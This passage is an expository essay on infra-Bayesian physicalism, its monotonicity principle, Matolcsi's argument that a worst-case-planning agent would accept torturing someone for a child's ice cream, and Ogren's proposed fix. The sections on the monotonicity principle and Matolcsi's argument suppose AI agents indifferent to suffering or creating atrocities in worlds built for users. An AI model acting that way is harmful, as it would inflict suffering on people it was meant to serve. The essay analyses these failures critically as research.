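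Even with a perfect list of independences and dependences, someone still has to work out whether every factored space that fits the list puts one variable before another. These spaces can contain hidden factors, with no obvious limit on their number, so a naive search might never end. Mayer's decidability proof shows that some method always ends for finite problems, but it could still take far too long to be useful. In the comments, Mayer named efficient inference as the probable next project after the proof, but Mayer's later posts are about infinite spaces.

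## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the monotonicity principle

Mayer's interest in the internals of computations extends to whether they contain suffering. The 2022 forum post *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted computations* asks what a superintelligent AI should do about a civilisation living inside an encrypted simulation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the computer's owner can't see whether the simulated people are thriving or in agony. Mayer commented that one key might decrypt such a computation into happy people and another into depressed people. Mayer thinks an adequate theory of experience could be applied directly to any computation, encrypted or not, to determine whether it contains suffering.

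Mayer also saw little difference between an encrypted program and an ordinary one that somebody else wrote, since we start out ignorant of both. The reply was that people can work out parts of an ordinary program, whereas breaking good encryption takes exponential computing power. Both points could be right, because a theory can define what a computation contains without giving a practical way to find out.

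Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in November 2021, is a theory of this kind for the related question of which computations the physical universe runs. Mayer does not make this connection, has no forum posts on IBP, and doesn't mention it in the comment.

### Planning for the worst case

IBP extends infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over how the world might be and picks the action with the highest expected utility. In Daniel Filan's April 2022 podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes how this can fail. An agent watches a stream of bits. It could learn the pattern in the even-numbered bits, but it has no hypothesis for the pattern in the odd-numbered ones. If it wrongly assumes that the odd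 bits are fair coin tosses, the mistake can stop it from learning the even bits too.

An infra-Bayesian agent instead holds a set C of distributions and picks the policy π that maximises

min over p in C of E_p[U | π],

the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set allows. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. It values the bet at 0.3 and would rather have a sure payment of 0.4. A Bayesian who averaged the range to 0.45 would take the bet. The cautious agent gets a guarantee in return: if the true distribution is anywhere in the set, its expected utility is at least the worst-case figure. Infra-Bayesians often picture an adversary called Murphy, who picks the worst distribution that the laws of the world permit.

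### Which computations the universe runs

Standard models of an agent separate it sharply from its environment and state every hypothesis in terms of what the agent will observe. The laws of physics don't specify what a particular camera will record, so the agent needs extra "bridge rules" to translate physical states into observations. This can make absurd hypotheses look reasonable. In Kosoy's example, a robot with a towel over its camera considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds except that a constant of nature changes when every pixel goes black. This is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics when the world is described in pixels, but extremely contrived in terms of particles and fields, because nothing in that description singles out the robot's camera.

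An IBP hypothesis is therefore a joint belief about computations and physics. It is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe that assigns an output to every program under consideration and x is a physical state that describes the whole history of the physical world. The hypothesis can link the two, for example by requiring that the number on a calculator's screen match the output of the program inside.

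The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and adds a third component, α, the set of computational universes consistent with the physical world. If every member of α gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, the universe has computed 7 × 9. If members give different answers, such as 16 and 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer. A smaller α therefore means more computations are running.

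Roughly, the rule for α is that one must be able to replace y with any other member of α, leave the physical state unchanged, and still satisfy the hypothesis. In a simple example, a single program outputs 0 or 1, the agent has no idea which, and the whole physical world is a lamp.

| How the lamp behaves | Probability that the program runs |
|---|---|
| On exactly when the output is 1 | 1 |
| On with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and 0.3 if it is 0 | At least 0.6 |
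| Always off | Anything from 0 to 1 |

In the first row, α can't be {0, 1}, because if the output is 0 and the lamp is off, swapping the output to 1 gives a combination that the hypothesis rules out. So α contains only the actual output, and the program runs. In the second row, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.3 and off with probability at least 0.1 under either output. The overlap is therefore 0.4, which is the highest probability that the program is not running.

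An agent can use the same test to find itself. It asks whether the physical world depends on which hand its source code would make it lift if it saw a red room. If it does, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

The test also applies to Mayer's encrypted simulation. In a typical scheme, the public key and the encrypted data together determine the hidden data, even though nobody could feasibly work it out. A simulation with a different outcome would leave different encrypted data, so by this test the universe runs the simulation despite the encryption. The test only determines which programs run, so we still need another way to decide which of them involve suffering.

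In IBP, a program with a given input either runs or doesn't, and further runs make no difference. To show why copies are hard to count, Kosoy asked Filan to imagine an AI running on two servers, then on two servers side by side, then on one server that computes every byte twice to catch errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one.

### The monotonicity principle

A lamp that is always off gives no sign of the program, but the original bridge transform still allows that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a more detailed description of the world might reveal computations that a coarser one misses. For all the agent knows, some unknown process beneath the level of quantum fields could encode suffering people. So whenever α is possible, every subset of α that contains y is possible too, and the agent can never rule out that a program is running, though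 it can be certain that one is.

This restricts what the agent can care about. Let L(y, α) be its loss, a number that is higher for worse outcomes. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it acts as if its loss were

L*(y, α) = the largest L(y, β) over all sets β within α that contain y.

Suppose the program is a person being tortured, with a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. Let the actual output be 0. If the program runs, α is {0} and L* is 10. If it doesn't, α is {0, 1}, which contains {0}, so L* is again 10, and so the agent has no reason to prevent the torture. Now suppose the program is a happy life, with a loss of −10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. L* is still −10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent still wants to create the life.

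The monotonicity principle states this as a condition on the loss function: if α is a subset of β, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, β). Running more computations can never make things worse, so the agent acts as if no event had negative value. It always treats the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and it never counts the addition of a separate world full of misery as a harm.

Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. They considered several responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that one should accept the consequence. They also argued that an AI that learned a user's values in this form might do little damage, because it would go wrong when choosing between destroying everything and something worse, and by then a great deal must already have gone wrong. However, they noted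 that an AI looking for a compromise between several users might build each of them a separate world, and Alice's ideal world might contain atrocities against copies of Bob.

Kosoy has sometimes suggested another defence, that the AI would create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly opposes this reasoning. The defence does seem weak, since it fails whenever suffering helps achieve something the AI values.

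### Matolcsi's argument

In the 2023 post, Matolcsi argues that the problem reaches beyond IBP. The argument has three premises:

- The agent plans for the worst case.
- For all the agent knows, the unobserved parts of the world could be running any computation.
- Each further copy of the same event adds less value or disvalue than the one before, and the addition shrinks towards zero.

Matolcsi then offers the agent a deal. If the agent creates a new person and tortures them for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream.

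For example, suppose n identical copies of the torture have a disvalue of 100·ln(1 + n), and the ice cream has a value of 1. If there are no other copies, the torture has a disvalue of 100·ln 2, or about 69, and the agent refuses. But if the worst case allows a million copies of this exact torture in places the agent can't observe, such as the insides of quarks, one more adds a disvalue of 100·ln(1,000,002/1,000,001), or about 0.0001, and the agent accepts.

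Hidden ice creams don't cancel this out, because Murphy chooses the worst case, which adds tortures and leaves out anything good. The real ice cream is therefore the first of its kind and keeps its full value, while the real torture is one among a million.

A large universe alone would not have this effect. Suppose a Bayesian expects a million hidden copies of both events, and m ice creams are worth 1.44·ln(1 + m), so that the first is again worth about 1. One more torture lowers utility by about 0.0001 and one more ice cream raises it by about 0.0000014, so the torture still outweighs the ice cream by about 69 to 1. The decision changes only when the agent expects many more copies of the bad event than of the good one, as it does under worst-case planning.

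### How well the premises hold up

An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, but it becomes less pessimistic about things it can observe. In the comments, one reader worried that an agent that always assumes the worst would do horrible things, since they would still count as improvements. The reply was that the agent sees that the chair in the room is intact and concludes that some law stops Murphy from breaking it. This reasoning doesn't extend to places the agent can't inspect.

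Another commenter noted that random disturbance usually makes things worse but would improve a minefield or a world designed for suffering. The commenter therefore proposed setting the utility of a fully randomised environment to zero and having Murphy push towards zero instead of towards the worst possible outcome. Murphy would then have no reason to fill quarks with torture, and the first copy would again cost 69. The commenter did not know whether infra-Bayesianism's proofs would still hold after this change.

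Kosoy replied that the monotonicity principle follows from infra-Bayesianism only if the agent's uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. If the agent knew that there were at most ten hidden copies of the torture, the harm from one more would be at least 100·ln(12/11), or about 8.7, and the agent would refuse the deal. In this example, the agent accepts only once the possible number of hidden copies reaches about a hundred.

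Kosoy's point is correct, and Matolcsi had already said that the result needs extra assumptions. They disagree about how much the result counts against infra-Bayesianism. IBP makes the assumption because it gives hypotheses good mathematical behaviour when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy conjectures that this matters for learning but says that nobody knows whether it is necessary. But it is hard to see what evidence could give an agent a firm limit on what happens in places it can't observe.

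**Copies.** Matolcsi supports this premise with a case much like Kosoy's servers. If a computer double-checks every step of a simulated torture, it in effect runs the torture twice, but this hardly seems twice as bad. The conclusion doesn't follow if every copy is as bad as the first, because the harm of the torture is then 69 however many other copies exist. It also doesn't follow if later copies matter less but never less than, say, 5 each, at least when the benefit is worth only 1.

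One commenter preferred to value copies fully. If copies count for less, a powerful AI would create the best possible lives first, then slightly worse ones, down to lives that are barely worth creating. Matolcsi preferred that outcome to a universe filled with copies of one optimal person, and thought that even if counting every copy fully would avoid the monotonicity principle, the need for such a fix points to a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism. IBP as it stands doesn't allow this fix, because it doesn't count copies at all. Once a computation has run, even somewhere hidden, running it again makes no difference to the value IBP assigns.

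### Removing the requirement

Kosoy later proposed a weaker condition on hypotheses, which Marcus Ogren developed in a LessWrong post dated 2 April 2025. A hypothesis here is a set of distributions over pairs (y, α), where y is in α. If it allows one pair, it must also allow the pairs made by swapping y for another member of α, so an agent can't be sure of a program's output unless the program runs. An agent can now believe that a program is not running, because the condition does not require the hypothesis to allow every smaller α as well.

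To get such hypotheses from physics, Ogren defines a "conservative" bridge transform, which keeps only the possibilities in which as little as possible is running and adds back the swaps that the condition requires. For the lamp that is always off, the original transform allowed α to be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, but the conservative one allows only {0, 1}, which means the program is not running. If the program is torture, the loss is now 10 when it runs and 0 when it doesn't, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. Ogren proves that the new transform always produces a valid hypothesis and can produce every valid hypothesis.

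Kosoy and Appel anticipated a problem with this change in their 2021 work. They had considered keeping only the largest sets, but expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn, because it breaks the rule that a more precise hypothesis gives more precise conclusions. In Ogren's example, an agent that knows nothing about a program's output or its link to physics concludes that the program isn't running. If its hypothesis instead fixes the output as 1, the agent concludes that the program is running. Narrowing the hypothesis has added a possibility that the broader one excluded. It is also strange that complete ignorance makes an agent confident that physics and computation are unconnected.

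The new condition also doesn't fully answer Matolcsi's argument. A hypothesis may still leave open whether some hidden process runs the torture. The agent then plans for the case in which it does, and if copies don't count, running the torture once more makes the outcome no worse by the agent's values. Agents no longer have to ignore suffering, but some combinations of beliefs and values still lead them to.

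Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a real limit on learning, namely that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in IBP. Researchers would like a regret bound, which limits how much worse an agent does than one that knew the truth from the start, but they first need a definition of regret that suits physicalist agents. In an informal note, Kosoy proposes focusing on learning facts about computations, because an agent exploring the physical world can make irreversible mistakes. Several proofs in IBP's treatment of quantum mechanics also rely on the monotonicity principle, and Ogren leaves open how that treatment would work without it. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists newer posts on the wider theory up to December 2025, but none after Ogren's has physicalism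 in its title.
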